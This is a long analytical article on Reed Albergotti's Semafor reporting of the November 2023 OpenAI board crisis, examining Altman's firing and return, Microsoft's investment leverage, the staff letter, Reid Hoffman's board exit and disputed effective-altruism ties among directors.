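# Reed Albergotti's coverage of the 2023 OpenAI board crisis

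## The five days at OpenAI and the reporter who covered them

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Late the following Tuesday, with most of the staff threatening to leave, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that three of the four directors who had removed him would go. Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, covered the crisis as it happened. He published several exclusive reports, based mostly on unnamed sources, and opinion columns. The board gave almost no public account of its reasons, so much of the early coverage, including Albergotti's, was an attempt to work out why it had acted.

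### A company under a nonprofit's control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in all areas, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they expected to raise as a nonprofit, so they created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit.

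OpenAI (2019) called the new company "capped-profit". Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times the investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, came before their own financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

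This left the nonprofit board with unusual freedom. At an ordinary startup the large investors tend to have seats on the board, and a founder often holds enough shares to resist being pushed out. Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI but, as The Fletcher School notes, had no seat on the nonprofit board. Altman owned no equity in the company, and for that reason the directors could fire him at any time, as Semafor's *Sam Altman was raising a VC fund when OpenAI fired him* (2023) pointed out on the day they did. Gulf Times put OpenAI's value in October 2023 at $86 billion. The people with the final word over that company had a formal duty to the mission and none to the shareholders. (OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The for-profit is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, and according to OpenAI the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation,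 still controls it.)

Six people sat on the nonprofit board when the crisis began. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, who had earlier run the startup accelerator Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, a co-founder, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three were independent. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Helen Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur.

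All of them except Toner had already been directors when OpenAI announced the 2019 structure. The board had shrunk from nine members to six during 2023, as Albergotti reported in *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), and Altman had been trying to add people to it. With six directors, four were enough for a majority.

### From the firing to the reinstatement

The main events ran as follows.

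- On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director, and it made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive.
- The same day Brockman, whom the board had removed as chair but meant to keep as an employee, resigned.
- On the evening of Saturday 18 November OpenAI executives negotiated over Altman's return and the board's immediate resignation, according to Albergotti's sources.
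- On Sunday 19 November OpenAI named a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. That is the date on the headline in Fortune's *OpenAI* page, though DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) puts the announcement on Monday.
- On Monday 20 November Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to follow them.
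- Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo.
- On Wednesday 29 November Altman formally took up the post again, as Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, reported.

D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to keep a seat. *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Sutskever took part in the firing, then publicly expressed regret and joined the call for the board to resign. In their messages to staff on the 29th, Altman and Taylor said that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board and that the new directors would oversee an independent review of what had happened.

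The board's public explanation was short. In the statement OpenAI (2023) published on the 17th, the directors said a review had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities. They gave no examples. Five days later, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that they had still refused to give specific reasons.

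### Effective altruism

Because the directors said so little, commentators looked at who they were, and many focused on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Its members started by comparing charitable causes and trying to send money where it would help the most. Part of the movement later prioritized the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, which led to ties with AI companies and people who worked on AI policy. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that both Toner and McCauley had worked in the movement, but commentators disagreed about how many of the directors belonged to it.

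EA already had a bad reputation. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been one of its most prominent supporters. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in early November 2023, about two weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman. On the Monday after the firing, Roberts (2023) drew the parallel between the two startups and their founders, both named Sam, in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*. The FTX fraud had nothing to do with AI safety, but its timing meant that a director's link to EA could count against that director with much of Silicon Valley before anyone outside the board knew what the board's complaint was.

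### Two explanations of the firing

Two explanations for the board's firing of Altman recur in the coverage. One is that OpenAI was building or selling AI too fast to be safe, and the other is that the directors no longer believed what he told them.

The safety-versus-commerce reading spread quickly. Soon after Altman's return, Biddle called it "the consensus" in *For OpenAI's CEO, the rules don't apply*. The evidence for it was circumstantial: the board had a duty to a safety mission, some of its members came from a movement that worries about AI, and less than two weeks before the firing OpenAI had held its first developer conference, where it announced a store for customised versions of ChatGPT. The board's own statement supported the candour reading, but it contained no detail that anyone could check.

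The two readings overlap more than the headlines suggested. Part-time directors who are supposed to keep a powerful technology safe depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is doing. If they can't trust what they hear, they can't do the job, whatever the untruths are about. A person familiar with the matter made roughly this argument to Semafor on 29 November, saying that Altman's lack of candour had made it impossible for the directors to uphold the mission. The readings differ on what would have happened to a chief executive who released products as fast as Altman did but kept the board fully informed. The directors would probably have kept that person if the candour reading is right, but would have had the same reason to act if the other reading is right.

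Albergotti's account of why the board fired Altman changed. On 18 November he published a memo in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Three days later, in a radio interview for Marketplace's *Why OpenAI’s board fired CEO Sam Altman* (2023), Albergotti said the opposite: "The disagreement was really around AI safety." When the interviewer asked whether Altman had paid too much attention to the business and too little to the implications of AI, Albergotti answered that this was "definitely the thing that got him ousted". On 29 November Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the negotiations over Altman's return, that the board had not fired him over risks from OpenAI's technology and had not been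 worried about the pace of its advances.

I would not put much weight on either of the first two.

*OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) printed in full a memo from Lightcap, an executive who was trying to calm the staff and who said the firing had surprised the management. In the Marketplace interview, Albergotti said he had spoken with some of the directors in the past but not since the firing. The source for the report of the 29th seems to have been closer to events, though Semafor did not name that person or say which side of the negotiations they were on.

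### Albergotti and Semafor's format

Albergotti had worked in investigative and business reporting before he covered the crisis. He spent 12 years at the Wall Street Journal, covering subjects from sports to white-collar crime, according to SXSW's *Reed Albergotti* page. There he reported on doping in Lance Armstrong's cycling team, and he later co-wrote a book about it, *Wheelmen*, with Vanessa O'Connell. He then covered sexual harassment in venture capital for The Information, a technology news site, and consumer electronics and companies such as Apple for the Washington Post. RAISE Summit's *Reed Albergotti* page describes him as Semafor's founding technology editor and lists a George Polk Award, an American journalism prize. He still held the Semafor post in mid-2026.

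Semafor splits its articles into parts. Gina Chua, then the site's executive editor, explained the format in *What is a Semaform, anyway?* (2022). The news comes first, followed by the reporter's opinion under the reporter's first name, so Albergotti's appears as "Reed's view". An article may also include "Room for Disagreement", which gives a counterargument; "The View From", which gives another perspective; and "Notable", which points to work by other outlets. Chua complained that traditional news articles mix fact and analysis so closely that readers have trouble telling them apart.

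The format makes it much easier to separate what Albergotti reported from what he thought, but it does not separate them completely. Chua wrote of "undisputed facts", but the news parts of Albergotti's OpenAI articles rest largely on anonymous sources and contain some analysis. The news part of the 18 November article includes the judgement that the terms of Microsoft's investment gave it "significant leverage", and that of the next day's article includes a guess that Reid Hoffman, a former director, might have been able to stop the firing.

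Semafor published five pieces that matter here.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Byline | Signed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | Altman's plans for a venture capital fund | None; Fortune credited Albergotti | None |
| 18 November | How much of its investment Microsoft had paid | Albergotti | None |
| 19 November | Hoffman's departure from the board | Albergotti | "Reed's view" |
| 21 November | Effective altruism and the firing | Semafor journalists | A colleague's |
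| 29 November | Uneasy staff after Altman's return | Albergotti, with a contribution from Gina Chon | "Reed's view" |

In the first of these, on the Friday evening, Semafor reported that Altman had been raising money for a fund to invest in "hard tech", citing one person familiar with the matter. It added that founders had long wondered about his network of investments, but said it was unclear whether any of this was related to the firing. Fortune (2023) repeated the news under Albergotti's name that day, with the same caveat.

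The 21 November article contains the harshest line in Semafor's coverage, an opinion from Albergotti's colleague that EA's followers seem "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* quoted and disputed the line the next day. Albergotti was gentler about the directors in his Marketplace interview. He called them "well-meaning people" who saw the firing as a moral stand, and said they could be totally wrong but were genuine in their conviction.

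Albergotti gave a second interview that Tuesday, for the podcast episode *OpenAI’s Employee Revolt & Turkey Travel Tips 11/21/23* (2023), about OpenAI's governance and what Microsoft stood to gain. On air, no heading separated his reporting from his opinion. He told Marketplace that, barring some unknown factor, OpenAI had no long-term future. Late that day, the company announced that Altman was coming back.

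## Microsoft's money and the staff revolt

Albergotti's first bylined article of the crisis came out on Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing. People familiar with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft told Albergotti that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of its $10 billion investment. It was paying in instalments, and a significant portion of the funding was cloud computing time instead of cash.

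Albergotti did not say how small the fraction was, how much of the $10 billion was compute, or what had to happen before Microsoft paid the next tranche. All the sources on the investment were anonymous, and both companies declined to comment. The one document in the article, the Lightcap memo to staff, did not cover the terms of the deal. People who wanted the directors to back down had a reason to publicise how much money OpenAI still stood to lose, and Albergotti did not say whether any of them were among the sources. At least one outlet that picked up the story overstated it. TechRadar's headline, *Most of Microsoft's $10bn investment in OpenAI has gone on cloud*, changed Albergotti's "a significant portion" to "most".

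### Semafor's earlier report on the deal

Well before the crisis, Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (9 January 2023) reported that Microsoft was in talks to invest $10 billion in a round that would value OpenAI at $29 billion. The article cited people familiar with the matter and documents sent to prospective investors. Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recouped its investment. After that, Microsoft would hold 49%, other investors another 49% and the nonprofit parent 2%, with a profit cap that varied by investor group.

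Fortune (2023) credited Semafor with first reporting the $10 billion figure, and said in a second article (Fortune, 2023) that Microsoft proposed to pay over several years. Two weeks later, Microsoft confirmed a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" but did not give its exact size (Capelouto, 2023, *Microsoft announces new multi-billion dollar investment in ChatGPT creator OpenAI*).

The January article also included Albergotti's signed view, which argued that the investment "isn't much of a gamble" for Microsoft because OpenAI would spend most of the money on Microsoft's own cloud. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had similarly written in a 2019 email that the real money for Microsoft would come from cloud revenue. That email is among more than 200 court documents that GeekWire reviewed in early 2026. They come from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused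 the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping it do so. Musk's side chose the exhibits, so they are a partial record.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the risk differently when the case came to trial in May 2026. He testified that the return could just as easily have been zero and that Microsoft had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported. Albergotti's argument accounts for the cash better than for the computing power. The money OpenAI spent on Microsoft's cloud did come back to Microsoft, but Microsoft's own teams could not use the servers while OpenAI was using them.

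### How the terms gave Microsoft leverage

On 18 November Albergotti concluded that the terms gave Microsoft leverage over OpenAI, but he did not explain most of his reasoning.

The instalments mattered because OpenAI was spending fast. Albergotti described a hiring spree and heavy spending on technology. A company spending that fast needs its next payment, and the investor can delay it or argue over the conditions. If Microsoft had wired the full $10 billion in January, the directors could have ignored its opinion of them for some time.

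Receiving part of the investment as compute tied OpenAI to Microsoft more closely than cash would have, because OpenAI could use the compute only on Microsoft's servers. OpenAI was also not free to buy computing elsewhere. GeekWire reported that Microsoft had obtained exclusive cloud computing rights in return for its 2019 investment. In a break with Microsoft, OpenAI would therefore have lost both funding and the machines it used to train and run its models. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in early 2026 that three years earlier the company had "relied on a single compute provider".

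Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Albergotti reported that these would let it keep running the current models on its own servers if the relationship broke down. Its customers would have noticed little at first. Nadella made the same point publicly on the day of the firing, writing in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" to deliver its planned products.

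Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Albergotti pointed out that Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into Windows, Office and the coding site GitHub, so trouble with it could affect the results of a $2.75 trillion company. Microsoft's rights to the current models would not have given it the next ones. Runtime's *Microsoft doubles down on Sam Altman* noted that Microsoft could use the models but had no control over the people who developed them. According to GeekWire, the contract at the time also let OpenAI's board cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that the company had reached artificial general intelligence. Still, a break would have hurt OpenAI within weeks or months and Microsoft more slowly, so Albergotti seems right that Microsoft had the stronger position.

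Albergotti said it was unclear whether OpenAI had violated its contract with Microsoft by suddenly removing Altman. Later evidence suggests it probably had not. A 2019 internal OpenAI memo described by GeekWire gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. GeekWire did not list dismissing a chief executive among them, though its list may be incomplete. The board did not consult Microsoft, and Murati phoned Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

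### The job offer and the letter

Microsoft spent that Saturday preparing to hire Altman. By the evening its president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which the company could register as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Nadella texted Altman the plan. Late on Sunday, Pacific time, with Altman still out, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new research team.

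Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion to match employees' pay and unvested shares. Nadella confirmed that figure in a deposition, but Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reported that Nadella acknowledged a sum of up to $29 billion on the witness stand. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that one reason for the offer was to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI.

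On Monday the staff published their letter to the board. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit in protest* (Zahn, 2023) quoted its charge that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". The employees said they might resign and join the Microsoft subsidiary "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors. They added that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for every OpenAI employee. Mobile World Live reported that they also wanted Brockman reinstated and had asked for Bret Taylor and former congressman Will Hurd as the independent directors.

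Press reports give different signature counts because the number grew so quickly. Zahn reported nearly 600. The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023) gave about 650 and then 730, and Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave at least 725 on the Tuesday. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so the later figures are roughly 95% of the company. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had fired Altman, also signed.

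Albergotti's written coverage deals mainly with the aftermath of the revolt, in the 29 November article about staff who were still uneasy after Altman's return. He discussed the revolt on air while it was happening, in *OpenAI’s Employee Revolt & Turkey Travel Tips*, along with the offers that other large technology companies were making to OpenAI's staff. Microsoft's shares had just closed at a record high.

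### Which pressure moved the board

The leverage Albergotti had described came from Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, which covered money Microsoft had not yet paid, servers and rights to the models. In the end, the directors faced the prospect of a company with almost no employees. Two of them later testified about how that prospect affected them.

In *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, Luciano-Adams (2026) reported Toner's testimony that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Toner said the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Sutskever said he reversed his position because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called it "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra.

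Neither of them mentioned the tranches in these accounts. In GeekWire's account of the messages from those days, Microsoft does not threaten to stop paying or to cut off the servers, and Nadella kept publicly promising to continue the partnership. Microsoft may not have needed to make a threat, since the directors could work out the risk for themselves. But there is no direct evidence that the unpaid money changed anyone's vote, while there is sworn testimony that the staff's threat did.

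The contract still mattered to that threat, because hundreds of researchers can't easily continue their work at a company that lacks the computing power or the rights to their models. Microsoft had both, as well as the money to replace what they would lose by leaving. On the Saturday, Albergotti wrote that Microsoft could probably attract talent and train models on its own, but he did not suggest that the talent might be OpenAI's entire staff. Microsoft had made no public offer at that point.

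It is also hard to know how many employees would have left. They wrote only that they "may choose to resign". The Decoder cited a report that Altman's move to Microsoft was not final, and that people involved saw the announcement as a holding pattern while talks continued. Jones (2023) recounted in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* that Nadella avoided the question when Bloomberg asked on Monday whether Altman was technically a Microsoft employee. The directors had to decide without knowing whether the employees would carry out their threat.

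Besides loyalty to Altman, employees had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI had been planning to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the $29 billion valuation in a similar sale at the start of the year. Those who expected to sell stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed first. Investors faced the same fall in value and, according to Jones, were considering legal action against the directors. The Decoder cited a report that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic, a rival AI company.

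### Microsoft and the new board

The staff got most of what they asked for. Altman came back, and Taylor joined the board. But D'Angelo kept his seat, although the letter had called for every director to leave, and Hurd did not get a seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats either, though a person familiar with the negotiations told Semafor that they had at first pushed to keep them.

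Microsoft had some influence over the choice of new directors. On the Tuesday, Altman texted possible names to Nadella and other Microsoft executives, who rejected some outright. Nadella testified that he had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. GeekWire called the arrangement "something closer to a shadow veto". That may be a little strong, since Smith called relying on Larry Summers "too risky" and Summers joined the board anyway.

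Microsoft's formal gain was modest. Nadella had said on the Monday that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes in OpenAI's governance. On 29 November, OpenAI announced a non-voting observer seat for Microsoft. The observer could learn in advance of a plan to fire the chief executive, but could not vote against it.

### Later figures on the investment

Microsoft did not publish a figure for how much it had paid by November 2023, so Albergotti's "fraction" remains unconfirmed, but its later accounts support the claim that it paid in stages. Usvyatsky and McKenna (2025), in *Microsoft starts talking about OpenAI, but disclosures still fall far short*, pointed to a filing in which Microsoft reported a total commitment of $13 billion, of which it had funded $11.6 billion by 30 September 2025. According to its annual report, Microsoft had funded $11.9 billion by 30 June 2026.

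The $13 billion covers three rounds, which Quartz (2026) listed as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. If Microsoft funded the older rounds first, about $8.6 billion of the last $10 billion had reached OpenAI by September 2025, almost two years after Albergotti's article. The filings do not show how much of that was compute.

Michael Wetter, a Microsoft deals executive, testified at the trial that the company had spent more than $100 billion on the partnership up to June 2026. According to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft spent over $100 billion on OpenAI partnership* (2026), that total includes the original investments as well as the cost of building data centres and hosting OpenAI's computing. It therefore does not correct the $13 billion figure, but it shows that data centres and hosting came to cost Microsoft far more than its investment in OpenAI. Money also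 flowed back to Microsoft, much as Albergotti had expected in January 2023. The company recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026.

Microsoft's contractual power was easier to see in 2025 than during the crisis. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and a large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI making the change by the end of the year. Microsoft had to approve the change under rights it had obtained in 2019. In the October 2025 settlement, Microsoft ended up with a stake of about 27%, worth some $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft told investors that it had "roughly 10Xed" its investment.

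In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing needs, and within a week OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud division. A further amendment in April 2026, described in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, made Microsoft's licence to the models non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud provider.

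## Who sat on the board: Reid Hoffman and the effective altruists

Microsoft and the staff could pressure the directors, but only the directors had a vote. Two Semafor articles covered the board's membership. On Sunday 19 November, Albergotti reported on Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and early OpenAI donor, who had left the board eight months before the firing. On Tuesday 21 November, Albergotti and a colleague, Louise Matsakis, wrote about the directors' links to effective altruism. The opinion part of each article blamed inexperience.

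### How Hoffman left

Hoffman announced in March 2023 that he was leaving OpenAI's board to avoid conflicts of interest as he backed more AI companies. Malay Mail (2023) reported that his venture capital firm, Greylock, was funding businesses that paid for OpenAI's tools. One was Tome, which made a presentation generator. Hoffman wrote that by leaving he could "proactively put to rest any downstream potential issues" for OpenAI and for the companies he had backed. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which makes a chatbot called Pi.

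Albergotti added that Hoffman had not wanted to leave the board. People familiar with the situation said that Altman had insisted that he leave and that Hoffman was privately unhappy. One of them said Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, telling people that the company existed largely to help his co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman.

This is compatible with Hoffman's public statement, since he could have been pressured to leave over a conflict of interest and still truthfully said he was leaving to avoid one. But the sources were anonymous, and the details about Inflection give only Hoffman's side of the dispute. Altman did not respond to Albergotti, and Hoffman declined to comment.

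### The argument in "Reed's view"

Albergotti thought Hoffman "had a point" about staying on the board. He argued that, at startups, a director with an apparent conflict of interest can be better than an inexperienced one. Hoffman had helped build PayPal and LinkedIn, had invested in many startups, and knew how to handle a dispute among managers constructively.

Albergotti did not say which of the remaining directors lacked experience. D'Angelo ran Quora and Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, so the description fits Toner and McCauley best, though McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. The claim is more convincing as a comment on how the directors acted. They did not consult Microsoft first, and they had no fuller public explanation ready. Someone who had been through a few such disputes would probably have warned them against both mistakes.

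Albergotti then argued that Hoffman had little motive to harm OpenAI. His fortune and reputation would not suffer much if Inflection failed, so he had no reason to leak confidential information or sabotage OpenAI. Inflection also seemed "a very different kind of company", and Hoffman did not run it day to day.

But the news part of the same article calls Inflection "a competing AI company". Malay Mail described Inflection's technology as similar to OpenAI's, and Platformer called the company a rival.

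Sabotage is also a narrow test of a conflict of interest. Even an honest director with interests on both sides sees plans for unreleased products and votes on decisions that affect what his other companies pay. Albergotti's column left out another of Hoffman's ties, his seat on Microsoft's board since 2017, which IBTimes UK's *Former OpenAI Director Says He Is Still Unsure* (2023) noted. Hoffman would therefore have had duties to both sides of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

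Boards usually handle such conflicts by recusal, in which the director leaves the room for certain briefings and votes. In a Fortune (2023) article about AI conflicts on the boards of large technology companies, the governance expert Nell Minow doubted that recusal would work because AI affects "every aspect of operations and strategy". Her objection applies even more to a company whose whole business is AI.

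OpenAI had lost directors over conflicts before. Musk stepped back in 2018, citing Tesla's work on self-driving cars, though Fortune (2023) mentioned reports of a power struggle. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* says Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants on EA principles, resigned in the autumn of 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Hoffman had co-founded a competitor, so his case for staying was weaker than Karnofsky's. But he could have complained of uneven treatment, since D'Angelo kept his seat even though his company ran Poe, a platform for AI chatbots.

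Albergotti wrote that Hoffman "believes AI can help people", whereas Sutskever and others on the board worried that it could threaten humanity. A person can believe both, as Altman did. In May 2023 he joined hundreds of researchers and public figures in signing a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

Albergotti judged the board by startup standards, calling the way it had removed Altman "unheard of at any tech startup". OpenAI's structure was partly meant to let its board act differently from a startup's. An investor whose firm profits when AI products sell may be very useful to a growing company but less suited to restraining it. Platformer made the more defensible point that the board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, and by November 2023 had arguably tilted away from the corporate side. Someone could want that balance restored and still think Hoffman's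 conflicts of interest could do harm.

Albergotti argued that the governance structure and Altman's lack of equity had left Altman and OpenAI vulnerable. Some investors had refused to put money into OpenAI because Altman owned none of it, as Semafor had reported that March.

Albergotti was right about the structure, but Altman's lack of equity probably mattered less. Shares protect a founder when they carry votes to elect directors. Investors in OpenAI's for-profit company did not elect the nonprofit board, so a stake would not have given Altman the votes to replace anyone. Under OpenAI's rules, it would also have barred him from voting as a director on some matters.

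### Counting the votes

In the news part of the article, Albergotti suggested that Hoffman might have had enough stature to stop the firing, and that the board's drop from nine directors to six had put Altman at a disadvantage. Counting votes helps to test both claims, assuming that removing the chief executive takes a majority of the directors in office. Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had four votes between them.

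| Directors in office | Votes needed | Are four votes enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the board in November 2023) | 4 | Yes |
| 7 (Hoffman stays) | 4 | Yes |
| 8 (Hoffman and one other stay) | 5 | No |
| 9 (nobody leaves) | 5 | No |

Hoffman's vote alone would therefore not have saved Altman. At least two of the three departed directors would have had to stay and side with him. Fortune reported that the other two who left in 2023 were Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, a director at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink. The staff later asked for Hurd as an independent director, so they presumably expected him to be sympathetic. It is harder to guess how Zilis would have voted.

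The count also bears on whether the vote was unanimous, which Albergotti left open. If the firing needed four votes out of six, and neither Altman nor Brockman supported it, the other four all had to agree. Hoffman would then have needed to change only one mind. The argument from his stature is plausible, since Sutskever changed his mind within three days, although under far more pressure than one colleague could apply.

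Hoffman would probably have tried. Within weeks of the firing, he said "we're in a much better place in the world" with Altman back in charge, IBTimes UK reported. He also said he still did not know why the board had acted.

But Hoffman would have had to hear about the plan in time. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he sent a 52-page memo only to the independent directors because he wasn't discussing the matter with anyone else. Hoffman might have counted as independent, but the others could well have left him out if they thought he would warn Altman.

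Albergotti was right that the shrinking board exposed Altman, but Hoffman's seat was only part of the reason. In the same testimony, given in October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible with the directors then in office. He was waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures of 2023 gave him that majority. If Hoffman had stayed and the others had still left, Altman would have had perhaps three reliable votes out of seven, including his own, and Sutskever's condition would still have been met.

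### The article on effective altruism

Matsakis and Albergotti published *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* on the Tuesday, hours before OpenAI announced that Altman would return. It opened with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given millions to AI startups and to nonprofits linked to effective altruism. According to the article, Tallinn was now "questioning the merits of running companies based on the philosophy".

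Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on such governance "working as intended". His criticism was limited to voluntary arrangements. Someone who still held all of the movement's beliefs could agree with it and conclude that governments should regulate AI companies. At least one reader in the movement objected at the time that Semafor had made Tallinn sound like a defector.

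The OpenAI crisis added to doubts that Tallinn already held and that Albergotti had written about seven months earlier. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn said he had invested more than $100 million in startups in the hope of steering AI towards safety. He had led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic and argued for a safety researcher he trusted to join its board. "Plan A failed," he said. He considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the labs, but was not sure that anyone should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

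Albergotti's signed view in that April article is somewhat at odds with the November column about Hoffman, in which Albergotti wanted a venture capitalist on the board. In April, Albergotti doubted that regulation could stop dangerous AI and proposed that the US government hire leading researchers to develop it in national laboratories. Albergotti wrote that one advantage was the government's lack of a profit motive.

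The headline's claim of a backlash has better support than the story about Tallinn. The day before the article appeared, Roberts quoted Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is a hostile name for people who want to slow AI down.) The day after the article, the head of the AI company Cohere criticised the movement's "self righteousness" in a letter to staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Cohere CEO Slams Effective Altruism After OpenAI Drama* (2023). The hostility lasted, and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described how the Trump administration attacked EA for promoting AI "doom".

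Altman's side contributed to some of the backlash. An unsigned account, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, reports that Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications manager advising Altman, blamed the firing on effective altruists who he said had seized control, and pressed Altman's side to fight back hard on social media. There is no evidence that Lehane influenced Semafor's article, but blaming EA was useful to Altman's side while it was still negotiating with the board.

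### The dispute over D'Angelo

The article said that people with "deep ties to effective altruism" held three of the board's six seats: Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. It added that Sutskever's views on AI were generally sympathetic to the movement.

Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind the newsletter Obsolete, disputed this the next day. Lovely accepted that Toner and McCauley had deep ties and, like Semafor, rejected OpenAI's earlier claim that none of its directors were effective altruists. Loeber's timeline offers some further support in Toner's case. Toner joined the board at about the time Karnofsky left it, and Loeber infers from their connection through Open Philanthropy that Karnofsky picked her.

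The evidence tying D'Angelo to effective altruism was much thinner. Semafor noted that he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, and that he sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. It also said he had repeatedly voiced concerns about AI similar to those of effective altruists, but according to Lovely it gave no links to support this.

Lovely asked several long-standing members of the movement, none of whom thought D'Angelo belonged to it. Lovely also searched the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. A private sympathiser might never be mentioned there, but someone with deep ties to a movement that writes so much online probably would be. Other outlets were more careful than Semafor. Roberts wrote of "at least two" directors with ties to EA, naming Toner and McCauley,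 and Platformer named the same two.

Lovely objected to counting Sutskever as sympathetic to EA, noting that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had also worried about superintelligent machines. By Semafor's standard, they would count as sympathetic too, although Turing died decades before the movement existed.

The number matters because it affects how much influence readers could infer these directors had. Three directors would have made up half the board and cast three of the four votes against Altman, while two would have made up a third and needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever to act.

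### Bankman-Fried's money

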